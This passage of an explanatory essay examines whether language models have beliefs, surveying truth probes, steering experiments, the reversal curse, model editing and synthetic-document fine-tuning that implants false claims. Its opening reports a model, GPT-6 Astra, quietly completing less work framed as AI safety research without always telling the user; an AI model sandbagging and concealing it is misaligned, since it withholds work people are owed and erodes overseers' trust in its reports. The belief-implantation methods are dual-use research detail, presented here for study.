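In November 2026, OpenAI published a comparison that offers a more controlled way to infer an attitude from action. Its researchers gave the model GPT-6 Astra matched pairs of programming tasks. According to the Chinese technology news site IT之家, in *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, the code in each pair was technically the same, but names, comments and documentation presented the work as research on either AI safety or AI capabilities. Astra completed less of the work when it appeared to be safety research, and it didn't always tell the user that it was holding back. Since the tasks required the same skills, the difference must have come from the description, and it is natural to suspect that Astra had some attitude towards the work described.

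It is harder to say which attitude explains the result. Marcus Williams, one of the researchers, suggests that the model thinks such tasks are sketchy but doesn't want to refuse openly (quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*). This explanation combines a belief with a desire, but other explanations would fit the same result. Astra might consider the work harmless and care less about finishing it, or training might have left it with a habit of doing less when certain words appear.

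Two further findings support Williams's explanation. Instructions to be careful widened the gap, and it almost disappeared when the researchers excluded every run in which Astra's written reasoning contained even a passing ethical doubt. OpenAI regards excessive caution as the simplest explanation but can't rule out motives that don't appear in the written reasoning.

The comparison also bears on experiments that supply a goal in the prompt. Astra had a clear task in both cases and quietly did less of one, so an interpreter can't assume that an agent wants what its user asked for. If the imaginary agent skipped its slow test, the interpreter might conclude that it was at least 95% sure the repair worked, when it actually cared little whether the repair worked.

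## Reading beliefs from a model's internal activity

If an interpreter could read an agent's confidence directly, they wouldn't have to infer it from whether the agent ran its slow test, and how much the agent cared about the repair would matter less. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest looking for that confidence in a language model's activations. They hope to find what they call an internal representation of truth, a mechanism that tags a sentence as true or false, or with some degree of confidence, and then helps determine the model's output.

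Herrmann and Levinstein compare reading beliefs from a model's internal activity to scanning someone's brain while she considers a claim and working out from the scan alone whether she believes it. People attribute beliefs to their neighbours without scans, and Herrmann and Levinstein accept that many theories of belief don't require an internal marker of what is believed. Their reasons for looking inside the model are largely practical. Suppose a company uses an LLM to interview job applicants and recommend whom to hire. The model can produce a respectable justification for almost any recommendation, so the justification doesn't reveal whether race or gender played a part, but a reliable way of reading the model's internal states might.

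Researchers had already used similar methods to detect something simpler than belief, the state of a game board. Goldstein and Levinstein describe an experiment in which Kenneth Li and others trained a small language model on lists of moves in Othello, such as "F5 D6 C3", without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. The model learned to output mostly legal moves. To find out how, the researchers trained probes, which are small separate classifiers that predict some property from a model's activations without seeing the text. These probes predicted whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of only 1.7%. The model had apparently learned a good deal about the board from the moves.

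### How a truth probe works

To train a truth probe, researchers collect sentences they know to be true or false and run each one through the model. They record the activations at one layer, usually for the last token, because only its activations can reflect the whole sentence. They then train the probe to predict the labels "true" and "false" from these activations.

A model such as Llama 3.1 8B computes 4,096 numbers per token at each layer, but the idea is easier to see with two. Suppose true sentences like "Paris is in France" produce activations near (1, 2), and false ones like "Paris is in Japan" produce activations near (−1, −2). Subtracting the false average from the true average gives (2, 4), which points in the same direction as (1, 2). The probe can therefore score any sentence by adding its first number to twice its second:

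*s* = 1 × (first number) + 2 × (second number)

"Paris is in France" scores 1 + 4 = 5, and "Paris is in Japan" scores −5. A standard formula turns the score into a number between 0 and 1:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*))

The true sentence gets 0.993 and the false one 0.007. If a new sentence, "Oslo is in Norway", is at (0.5, 1.5), its score is 3.5 and the probe outputs 0.97. Researchers call the direction in which the scores rise a truth direction. They often find it by starting with arbitrary weights and adjusting them to fit the labels. Some probes use a small neural network instead of a straight line.

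### The first attempts

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, illustrate how telling true sentences from false ones could help a model predict text. The statement that the sun orbits the Earth is often followed by a remark that this is an old misconception, while the statement that the Earth orbits the sun is more likely to be followed by something about the other planets.

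They also explain how a model might output a falsehood that it could recognise as false. For example, Tiztoutine is a town in Morocco, which is a kingdom, but sentences about African towns often contain "the republic of". Once a model has output those words, "Morocco" no longer fits, so their example sentence ends with "Niger" instead.

Azaria and Mitchell wrote or generated 6,084 sentences on cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. They built most of them from tables and made false ones by taking a value from another row, which turned "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" into "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". They trained each probe on five topics and tested it on the sixth, to check that it hadn't just learned something about the topics it was trained on. Average accuracy was 71% for Meta's OPT-6.7b, at its best layer, and 83% for Llama 2 7b.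 When they instead gave OPT five labelled examples and compared the probabilities it assigned to "true" and "false", accuracy was only about 54%.

This method requires people to know the right answers. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, had tried to do without them, because people may one day want to know what a model has worked out about questions they can't answer themselves. They took a yes-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", and gave the model one text that answered yes and another that answered no. Whatever the right answer, exactly one of the texts is correct. They trained a probe to give the two texts numbers, *p*⁺ and *p*⁻, that made this quantity as small as possible on average:

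loss = [*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + [min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)]²

The first term penalises inconsistency, since the two numbers should add up to 1. The second penalises uncertainty. A probe that gives both texts 0.5 is consistent but has a loss of 0.25, while one that gives them 0.99 and 0.01 has a loss of 0.0001. Nothing in the formula indicates whether cats are mammals, so the method sorts texts into two groups without establishing which group is the true one. When testing the method, Burns and colleagues used whichever labelling gave the higher accuracy.

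Across ten datasets and five models, these probes averaged 71.2% accuracy, against 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for probes trained with labels. The averages exclude a sixth model because it had trained on most of the datasets. When Burns and colleagues put a series of wrongly answered questions before each new one, the accuracy of answers from one model, UnifiedQA, dropped from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe's accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The wrong answers in the context had changed the model's output without removing the information the probe relied on. If that information was a belief, the probe could detect it even when the model's answers were misleading.

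### The trouble with "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt both methods for LLaMA 30b, a larger Meta model, and tried them on negated sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Azaria and Mitchell's sentences had contained almost no negations. Accuracy on scientific facts, for labelled probes at three late layers, was as follows:

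| Layer | Original sentences | Negated sentences, after training without negations | Negated sentences, after training with some negations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 83% | 41% | 53% |
| Fourth from last | 82% | 37% | 57% |
| Eighth from last | 81% | 37% | 60% |

For the last column, the training data included the original version of every negated fact in the test, along with 550 negated sentences about companies. The probes still did little better than guessing.

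A probe that is right only 37% of the time must have picked up some pattern, since guessing would get 50%, and the toy example suggests which one. Suppose "Paris is not in Japan", which is true, lands at (1, −2), and "Paris is not in France", which is false, lands at (−1, 2). The first number tracks truth in all four sentences, while the second tracks it in ordinary sentences and reverses in negated ones. The probe learned to rely mostly on the second number, and nothing in its training data could have revealed the problem. It therefore gives "Paris is not in Japan" a score of 1 − 4 = −3 and outputs 0.05.

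The probes trained for consistency did even worse at finding the truth. They achieved a low loss, but their accuracy was between 50% and 57%, and 50% is the lowest possible score when the researcher may swap the labels. At the last layer, the average output was 0.97 for sentences without a negation and 0.04 for sentences with one. The probe had mostly learned to detect the word "not", and doing so satisfies both parts of the formula. Burns and colleagues had tried to prevent this by adjusting the activations so that the two kinds of text looked alike on average. Levinstein and Herrmann made the same adjustment, but it did not work.

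They agree that someone might find a better adjustment, and anyone can add negations to a dataset. They worry more about properties that are harder to separate from truth. Researchers need sentences that they can label with confidence and that the model is likely to know about. This excludes sentences such as "If the minimum wage is raised to $15 an hour, unemployment will increase". Nearly all the true sentences that remain will be widely believed and easy to verify online. A probe that detected either property would get almost every label right, but it would go wrong on the questions people most want to use it for.

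Checking that a sentence and its negation get opposite scores doesn't help much in distinguishing truth from properties such as being widely believed. On most settled questions, people widely believe either the sentence or its negation but not both, so a measure of popular belief would also score one high and the other low. Researchers can remove some of the confusion by including popular misconceptions. But they have to think of each rival property first, then find true sentences that lack it or false sentences that have it.

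A probe's output may also be accurate without being the model's credence. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone who forecasts share prices by asking an uncle who is always wrong and predicting the opposite. The forecasts are excellent and depend entirely on the uncle's answers, but the uncle doesn't believe them and keeps buying shares according to his own view. Similarly, a probe is trained to be accurate, and it may use the information in the activations better than the model does.

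In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the activations of Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model specialised in predicting events. The probes were much better calibrated than the model's stated forecasts: events they put at 70% came closer to happening 70% of the time. The same was true for two models in the GLM family. The title describes the better forecasts as something the models "know". But the probes may instead be correcting the models' overconfidence, and calibration alone can't rule this out. Testing whether the models act on the probes' forecasts or their own stated ones would help.

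### Four standards

Herrmann and Levinstein's 2024 paper draws on these failures and sets four standards for an internal state to count as a belief. A state can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

**Accuracy** requires that most of the sentences the state marks as true are true, on subjects where the model should know the answer. This matters because people attribute beliefs partly to explain success, and true beliefs explain success better than false ones. The requirement resembles Davidson's principle of charity, and researchers, like Davidson's interpreter, should begin with easy questions such as where Paris is. Lewis would have required only that the beliefs be reasonable given the subject's evidence. Herrmann and Levinstein find that attractive in theory, but it's hard to test because nobody knows which false beliefs would be reasonable for a model trained on most of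 the internet.

**Coherence** requires the markings to be consistent with each other. If the state marks "Paris is in France" as true, it should mark "Paris is not in France" as false. "The cup is to the right of the dog" should get the same result as "The dog is to the left of the cup", and the method should also work on sentences joined by "and" or "or". The requirement comes partly from theories of rational belief and partly from the fact that a measurement that changes with the wording is a poor one. Researchers can test coherence without knowing the answers. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is odd or even, but a coherent state should mark exactly one of the two as true.

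**Uniformity** requires the same method to work across topics. If a probe trained on cities also works on plants and arithmetic, a researcher has some reason to use it where she doesn't know the answer.

**Use** requires the state to guide what the model does, as a belief should. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that knows it is raining and has to recommend taking an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If researchers alter its activations so that "umbrellas help keep people dry" registers as false, and the model then recommends the newspaper, the altered state was probably guiding its advice.

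Use is the requirement that is most plausibly part of what belief is, because a state that never affected anything a subject did would hardly be a belief. Uniformity is the least plausible candidate. Herrmann and Levinstein call it a pragmatic requirement, adopted to make the representation useful to the people studying it, and they expect its practical meaning to change as techniques improve. A person's brain might store her beliefs about plants quite differently from her beliefs about numbers, and nobody would conclude that she had no beliefs about one of them. So a model that fails on uniformity may still have beliefs that researchers can't yet read. The preference for accuracy over reasonableness is also made for the researchers' benefit. Coherence is justified both as part of what belief is and as a help to researchers.

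People don't need the concessions in ordinary life. Alice doesn't check whether Bob's brain handles geography and cooking the same way, because she can find out what he thinks about either by living alongside him. For models, the demand for uniformity partly substitutes for that shared background, so it's important to know how far they meet it.

### Whether there is one direction for truth

Soon after Levinstein and Herrmann's test, Marks and Tegmark (2023) published encouraging results in *The Geometry of Truth*. They found that in sufficiently large models, a straight line could separate true from false factual statements, and that probes carried over between topics and sentence structures. However, the direction separating true from false statements about cities sometimes differed from the direction for statements about cities containing "not". Marks and Tegmark took seriously the possibility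 that models represent the truth of various kinds of statement without having a single feature for truth.

*Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) proposed that models still have a general truth feature, but that truth occupies two dimensions, as in the toy example. One direction tracks truth whether or not the sentence contains a negation, and the other reverses when it does. A probe trained only on sentences without negation mixes the two. Training on both kinds of sentence lets researchers pick out the general direction, which in the toy example means relying only on the first number.

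Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, repeated this analysis at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. At layer 7, the direction that reverses accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and the general direction for about 10%. At layer 12, where Bürger and colleagues had looked, each accounted for about 33%. By the middle layers, the general direction dominated. The two-dimensional picture therefore seems to describe a stage in the model's processing, after which the model represents truth separately from grammar. This can't fully explain why Levinstein and Herrmann's probes failed, because those probes were applied to the last few layers, though they were more complicated and the model was older.

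Poulis and colleagues then tested probes on harder sentences. They measured how often a probe scored a true sentence above a false one, so 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance and 0 means the probe always scores the false sentence higher. At layer 25, a probe trained on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" also worked on negated sentences and on pairs joined by "and". It did much worse on sentences like "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund". A probe trained on a two-city version of these sentences scored only 0.57 on the five-city version. One trained on five-city sentences scored 0.82, so the activations contained the information, but the two-city probe had learned the wrong direction for reading it.

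Arithmetic gave similar figures. A probe trained on sums with two operations scored below 0.65 on sums with three, such as "(37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13". But this may be weak evidence about uniformity, because a small model may not have worked out the answer by the time it reaches the full stop. In that case there is no belief to read, just as there would be none in a person who only glanced at the sum. Vicidomini (2026) provides some support for this interpretation, reporting that the truth signal lies along a single axis for facts a model knows and spreads out as the model knows less.

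The prompt also affects the truth direction. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before a simple fact, the direction at most layers was almost at right angles to the one they had found without the question. But with such a question, a probe trained on one-step arithmetic separated true city sentences from false ones almost perfectly. Perhaps models evaluate statements more uniformly when the context calls for evaluation. If so, a probe trained on bare sentences could measure the wrong thing when applied to an agent in the middle of a task.

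Other researchers disagree about how far truth directions generalise. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) compared probes on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Phi 4 Mini. Probes carried over between three sets of general-knowledge questions but mostly failed elsewhere, and most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity below 0.5. Orthogonal (right-angled) directions have a similarity of 0, while 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, so some pairs were less orthogonal than the title implies. The probes predicted whether the model's own answer was correct, which a model could represent separately from the truth of a sentence it has been given.

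Using the same Llama model, *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that probes trained on simple factual statements generally did better on MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions, than probes trained on MMLU itself. That is hard to explain if each kind of task has a completely separate direction. But *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) altered the presentation of statements and concluded that models' representations of truth rely on superficial resemblance. This would be unlike human knowledge, since a person who knows that Paris is in France still knows it when the sentence has a typo.

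Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) give the most favourable assessment in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, which tests all four standards. They found strong accuracy and moderate coherence in large models. Changing activations along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' behaviour, and training on varied data gave truth directions that were consistent across subjects. Results were especially good for individual attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. They conclude that LLMs can have beliefs on some standard philosophical accounts, including a minimal form of functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever plays the right role.

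The reported uniformity is partly a result of training the probe on varied data. A program that must find one direction for cities, plants and sums will find one that works for all of them, if any does. The important test is on subjects absent from the training data, where results are mixed. Overall, the evidence supports a fairly general direction for simple facts that a model knows, but it doesn't yet support trusting a probe on a long calculation or an unfamiliar kind of question. Poulis and colleagues' models also had between 2 and 9 billion parameters, and much larger reasoning models might behave differently.

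### Whether the model uses what the probe finds

A probe can find information that the model does not use. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* therefore calls for steering, which means changing activations during processing to see how the output changes. In one experiment, Marks and Tegmark asked a model whether a statement was true or false, then shifted the relevant activations from the "true" side towards the "false" side, or the other way. If the probabilities of the words "True" and "False" change accordingly, the model was probably using information along that direction to answer.

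*Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) shows why it is necessary to check a probe's findings by steering. The researchers trained probes for six internal states, then steered the model along the directions the probes found. Steering along most of these directions changed the model's behaviour as predicted. Steering along the direction for the audience's expertise did not, although a probe could read it from the activations. Someone who relied on the probe alone might have said the model believed it was addressing an expert, even though this made no difference to what it wrote.

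Successful steering is good evidence against this kind of mistake, but weaker evidence that the direction represents truth. If the direction tracked what most people believe, pushing the activations along it would probably still turn "True" into "False", because almost every sentence in the test is either both true and widely believed or neither. Beliefs also affect more than reports about what is true. The umbrella test is more demanding because nobody asks the model whether umbrellas keep people dry, and the altered state has to combine with a goal to change a recommendation. Herrmann and Levinstein note that no comprehensive tests of this kind exist yet, since nobody understands a model's overall procedure well enough to predict everything that a changed belief should affect.

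Training the probe on the model's own judgments can avoid arguments about truth. *Stories in Space* (Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues, 2026) gave a model a story one sentence at a time and asked after each sentence how happy, sad or frightening the story was on a scale from 0 to 10. In one story, the hero falls into a hole, finds some frightened creatures trapped further down, and rescues them. The model's happiness ratings fell and then recovered. Probes could predict the ratings from activations recorded when the model had received the story without the question. Steering towards happiness shifted the ratings in that direction.

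Because the probe was trained on the model's own ratings, nobody had to decide how sad the story really was, and the probe couldn't have learned the researchers' opinion instead of the model's. But the ratings are still outputs, and they might predict how a typical reader would rate the story, just as the model's rating of the word "exciting" might. The probe would then detect that prediction. The experiment is good evidence that something inside the model tracks the tone of a story and influences what the model outputs about it. Whether this is the model's own view of the story depends as much on its behaviour as on its activations.

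### Believing and accepting

Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that research of this kind starts in the wrong place. Their main example is the difference between believing a claim and accepting it, taken from the philosopher Michael Bratman. To accept a claim is to treat it as settled for some purpose. A defence lawyer may accept throughout a trial that her client is innocent, plan her questions accordingly and avoid contradicting herself, without believing it.

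The lawyer's acceptance would meet the four standards fairly well. It guides what she says, it fits with the other things she accepts, and she can do the same with claims on any subject. If her client is innocent, it is also accurate. Philosophers distinguish belief from acceptance by how each varies. Belief responds to evidence and should stay the same whether she is in court or at home, while acceptance can change with the practical stakes, and she may drop it when the trial ends. Friedman and Duede think existing probes are far too coarse to detect this difference. A probe that separates true from false sentences in one dataset does not show what would happen if the stakes changed.

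Friedman and Duede make a related point about fragmented belief. On some accounts, people hold different beliefs in different contexts. A man might give a street's new name on a form but its old name when giving directions, and an observer could discover this only by watching him in several contexts. Friedman and Duede therefore want researchers to begin with behaviour across many realistic settings, and to use probes and steering in support. They compare this to an argument in neuroscience that nobody can understand a brain without first studying the animal's behaviour.

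The best reply is that their argument counts only against using a probe in a single context, and researchers can read a probe in as many settings as they like. Suppose an agent is planning a route for a lorry carrying gravel, and a report in its context says that a bridge will bear the weight. The researchers could first change the evidence by adding that inspectors have found cracks. They could then restore the original report and change only the stakes by replacing the gravel with passengers. If the model believes that the bridge will hold, the probe's output for that claim should fall in the first case and stay roughly the same in the second, even if the agent chooses a longer route. If the model merely accepts the claim, the output might fall in both.

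This would be harder with behaviour alone. An agent that takes the longer route with passengers on board might have lost confidence in the bridge, or it might be as confident as before but less willing to take a risk, which is the umbrella problem again. With a person, an interpreter can wait until the lawyer goes home. A model has no equivalent, because its every output is a response to some context, and Levinstein and Herrmann point out that no prompt can reveal what the model really thinks outside of one. The bridge experiment has the same difficulty. The model might treat the mention of passengers as a hint that something is wrong with the bridge, and then changing the stakes would also change the evidence. Researchers would need several versions of the experiment to rule this out.

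Friedman and Duede are right that nobody has yet shown that a truth probe can pass such a test, and they acknowledge that designing the right data would be a research task. They also point out that the four standards apply only to beliefs at a single time. Herrmann and Levinstein postponed the question of how a model's beliefs should change or persist because the techniques for studying it were immature. Requiring the state to respond to evidence and not to stakes would fill part of this gap. It would also bring the two sides closer, since testing it takes both a probe and carefully varied situations. They would then disagree mostly about whether to start with the probe or the behaviour, and starting with the behaviour seems sensible for a coding agent with hours of recorded activity.

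### The researcher's categories

Researchers looked inside models partly to rely less on the assumptions people make about one another, but a probe can only find what someone trains it to find. Friedman and Duede illustrate the problem with Othello. The first probes were trained to detect black and white pieces, which is how a spectator would describe the board. Simple linear probes worked well once Neel Nanda and others switched to "mine" and "yours", as seen by the player about to move. Describing the board by color was a human choice, and it made the model's representation look more complicated than it was.

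Researchers studying belief must make more choices of this kind, and they can't check them against a game board. They decide which sentences count as true and which subjects to include. They also assume that the model represents the kind of claims that English sentences express. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest in a footnote that it might be better to study how a model itself represents possibilities. Burns and colleagues used no labels, but they still assumed that "yes" and "no" would be opposites in whatever representation they were looking for.

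So reading beliefs from a model's internal activity still involves human assumptions, but they are easier to test than the ones we make in conversation. If Alice assumes that Bob sees the world roughly as she does, she can't swap in a different assumption and run the same conversation again. The Othello researchers did essentially that with their model. We have some reason to trust a category, whoever proposed it, if it works on new subjects, still works when the text is reworded, and changes the model's behaviour when used for steering. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the belief or may represent it in terms that no one has tried.

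If researchers train and test a probe only on statements that people and models both get right, they can't easily tell whether it detects what the model believes or what is true. To separate the two, they need a claim that the model accepts but people know is false. A developer can create one by training the model on an invented fact.

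## What a model concludes from a newly trained fact

A person who learns one fact usually comes to believe several others. Suppose Alice tells Bob that her sister Clara is the town's new mayor. She doesn't need to add that the new mayor is Clara, that somebody else has left the job, or that Clara will have less free time. Anyone who knows Bob has heard the news can attribute all these beliefs to him, because they know from experience what people infer from such news.

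Researchers can test whether a language model draws further conclusions from a newly trained fact. They train an existing model further (fine-tuning) on text that states an invented fact, then ask it about other things that would follow if the fact were true.

### "A is B" and "B is A"

"Clara is the mayor" implies "the mayor is Clara". In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that models often fail to make even this simple inference. The researchers invented celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of a film called *A Journey Through Time*. Nobody had written about these people before, so a model could have learned about them only from the researchers' sentences.

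They fine-tuned GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, on 30 facts that put the name first and 30 that put the description first, each in 30 different wordings. Another 30 facts appeared in both orders, so that the model could learn that such sentences are reversible. Then they asked about the first two groups in wordings the model hadn't seen. The largest version of GPT-3 scored as follows:

| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
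|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50% is low partly because the model had to reproduce a whole description exactly, which is harder than reproducing a name.

When the prompt described the film's director, the model gave "Daphne Barrington" no higher a probability than a random name from the training data, so it wasn't close to the answer even where it scored zero. The same pattern appeared with smaller versions of GPT-3, a larger dataset and a model from the Llama family.

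Berglund and colleagues also tested for the effect in facts about real people. They asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it named a parent 79% of the time. When they gave it the parents it had named and asked for the child, it succeeded only 33% of the time, even with ten attempts at each question. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but it could not name him when asked for Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. This evidence is harder to interpret, because nobody outside OpenAI knows what GPT-4's training text contained, and "Tom Cruise" would be a better cue than "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" for most people too.

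### Why training works in one direction

When a model trains on the sentence about Daphne Barrington, the part of the loss that matters here is:

loss = −log P(description | name)

If the probability of the description rises from 0.001 to 0.5, this loss falls from 6.9 to 0.7. Training also adjusts the probability of the name, but only given the words before it, which don't include the description. The answer to a question about who directed the film depends on P(name | description), which is not in the loss. Berglund and colleagues suggest, as a sketch of an explanation, that each update changes what the model associates with the name but need not change what it associates with the description. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) likewise describes the training signal as intrinsically directional.

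To a person, "Daphne is the director" and "the director is Daphne" express one claim, so a single credence covers both. A model can give one a high probability and the other a low one without any arithmetic error, because they are different texts. These probabilities are still poor predictions, since writers often vary the order of a sentence. A good predictor trained on a fact in one order would also predict it in the other.

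Every version of GPT-3 that Berglund and colleagues tried got at least 96% of the reversals right when the original sentence was in the context. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, repeated the comparison with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. The model got almost none of the reversals right after fine-tuning on the celebrity sentences, but almost all of them right when the whole dataset was in the context. So these models could make the inference, but they didn't make it while learning the fact through fine-tuning.

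This is a problem for the idea, which Goldstein and Levinstein share with Chalmers, that a model's weights hold something like dispositional beliefs. If Bob has a dispositional belief that Clara is the mayor, he should be able to draw on it whether someone asks him who Clara is or who the mayor is. If we credited the fine-tuned GPT-3 with a belief about the film, we would have to say that it believes Daphne Barrington is the director but has no idea who the director is. It would be more accurate to say that the model has learned to answer one kind of question.

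Models can sometimes reverse a fact they were fine-tuned on. Lampinen and colleagues also built a large set of connected facts about 110 categories of animals and objects, using nonsense words in place of real ones, so that "gruds" (dogs) were a type of "abmes" (mammals). Fine-tuning alone produced some correct reversals, though fewer than putting the facts in the context. The model may have used related facts to make these reversals. For example, a model that has learned "birds include eagles" might link eagles back to birds because it has also learned that eagles have wings. Much of what a model learns in pretraining is connected to related facts in this way, and widely discussed facts appear in both orders anyway, so the reversal curse probably affects obscure and isolated facts most.

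Changing the training can also help models reverse facts. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on text in both directions, keeping names and similar phrases intact, and the models did far better at reversals. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, studied training in which a model must fill in hidden words. This raised accuracy on the invented celebrities from about zero to 86% for one type of model and 45% for another. But accuracy went back to zero if the training never hid the name. A model apparently has to practise predicting the name from the description before it can do so.

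Coda-Forno and colleagues then compared the activations for a fact with those for its reverse. The two were far apart, and a probe couldn't reliably tell whether a step led from a fact to its reverse or to some other fact. They conclude that the models probably store two separate entries, although their test could have missed a more complicated link. The improved answers might satisfy an interpretationist, but a representationalist who expected one stored belief to produce both answers should be less satisfied. It isn't obvious, though, that human brains always store facts that way either.

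Human memory is directional too. Most people recite the alphabet more slowly backwards than forwards, and psychologists have found that lists are generally harder to recall in reverse. Someone learning German may recognise "Regen" as the word for rain long before she can produce it herself. Berglund and colleagues mention these effects but know of none in people as stark as the one they found. The language learner could probably pick "Regen" out of a short list, whereas the fine-tuned model did no better with the right name than with a random one. Bob might forget Clara's name by next week, but he would know that he had once known who the mayor was.

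### Moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome

Researchers can also change a fact in a model without training it on new text, by directly calculating a change to its weights. In the best-known example of this model editing, a method that Kevin Meng and others introduced in 2022 can make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Anyone who came to believe this would have to revise many other beliefs, concluding, for example, that the tower is in Italy, that visitors to Paris can't climb it, and that a list of Roman landmarks is incomplete without it.

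Berglund and colleagues report that Meng's edits don't work in both directions. An edit that makes "The Eiffel Tower is in" continue with "Rome" may therefore leave the model's list of Roman landmarks unchanged. This is unsurprising because these methods treat part of a layer as a lookup table, with the activations at the end of the subject's name as the key. The edit changes what that key retrieves and doesn't address what "Rome" retrieves.

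*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested a newer editing method, AlphaEdit, on more elaborate claims, such as that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The edits often established one aspect or consequence of a claim but rarely affected how the model handled related tasks, and making many more edits for each claim didn't reliably help. The test was hard on AlphaEdit because the method replaces one item with another in a short sentence, and the researchers had to break several paragraphs of supporting detail for each claim into such sentences. Still, if a claim affects only the sentences someone has edited, there is little reason to call it a belief.

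### Thousands of documents about one false claim

Slocum and colleagues had much more success with synthetic document fine-tuning, which imitates the way a model learns in pretraining. For each false claim, the method works like this:

1. The researchers describe, in several paragraphs, a world in which the claim is true, including background, evidence and likely consequences.
2. Another language model writes 40,000 documents set in that world, such as news articles, textbook passages and academic papers, then revises them.
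3. The researchers put a short tag at the start of each document and mix in 40,000 ordinary web pages, so that the model doesn't start bringing up the claim in unrelated conversations.
4. They fine-tune a chatbot on the mixture.

They did this with 24 false claims, mostly using Llama 3.3 70B, and tested the results in three ways. To see whether a claim spread, they set tasks that involved it indirectly. For the cake claim, they asked the model to write software for a smart oven, describe safety rules for bakery kitchens and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. The models usually took the false claim into account. One model was trained on the claim that financial traders unconsciously favour prices related to the Fibonacci sequence. When asked to repair a trading program, it built Fibonacci ratios into the code and cited the invented researcher credited with discovering the effect.

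Slocum and colleagues also challenged the models. They told a model that its recent training had included something false and asked it to reason from first principles, asked it to find the errors in a text that contained the claim, and had another model argue against the claim over four turns. The models held to most of the claims and sometimes tried to persuade their opponent. Letting the models reason for longer made little difference. One reasoning model acknowledged that 350°F was common advice for cakes but still settled on 450°F. By contrast, when the researchers put a claim in a persuasive prompt instead of training on it, the model used it in related tasks but often abandoned it when challenged.

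Finally, they used truth probes to see whether the models represented the false claims the same way as true ones. The probes, trained on general knowledge, mostly classified the implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. The probes might have been detecting what the training documents asserted most often. They weren't simply detecting truth or popular opinion, since the claims were false and almost nobody outside the experiment believed them. The probes also gave similar results for claims that appeared only in a prompt, including ones the model gave up under pressure, so they didn't distinguish claims the model would defend from claims it was merely going along with. Friedman and Duede expected probes to miss a similar distinction, between belief and acceptance.

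A stricter test gave more varied results. The researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model, trained probes specifically to tell the false claims from the true ones, and tested each probe on a subject it hadn't trained on. The probes identified most of the false claims, but missed all of those about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about events shortly before then. A probe's success doesn't prove that the model disbelieves the false claims, because the synthetic documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe could have detected traces of that wording.

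### Plausibility, and what counts as a reason

How well a claim took hold depended heavily on its plausibility. Technical falsehoods, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane, and claims about recent events generally did well, while claims that contradicted basic knowledge did badly. A model trained on the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The probability that the model gave the false answer before training predicted much of this variation. The model's own ratings of each claim's plausibility were a relatively weak predictor.

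People also resist claims that conflict with much of what they already know, so an interpreter could have guessed this result. She would have been less likely to guess how little the source mattered. It made no difference whether the documents named respected institutions, fictional ones or none. Slocum and colleagues even headed every document with a warning that it was synthetic and meant to instil a false belief. When asked directly, the models could easily identify such documents as untrustworthy, but training on them still implanted every kind of claim about as well as before, except the most blatant falsehoods.

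A person who read thousands of articles that all came with this warning would probably not start baking cakes at 450°F. Lewis's version of charity tells an interpreter to expect the beliefs she would have formed from the same evidence, and here that advice fails even though she knows exactly what the evidence was. Training the model on conversations with an instruction to pretend that the false claim was true did stop the claims from taking hold. Without the instruction, the model went back to the ordinary facts. Slocum and colleagues suggest that the training changed how the model plays a part but not how it usually answers.

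When the researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of one description, it answered direct questions as well as a model trained on varied documents, but it was much worse at applying the claim elsewhere. Varied documents mention many more consequences and presumably state the claim in both orders, whereas Alice told Bob about Clara only once. So some of what a model seems to infer from the claim may be repeated from the documents.

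### When training spreads too far

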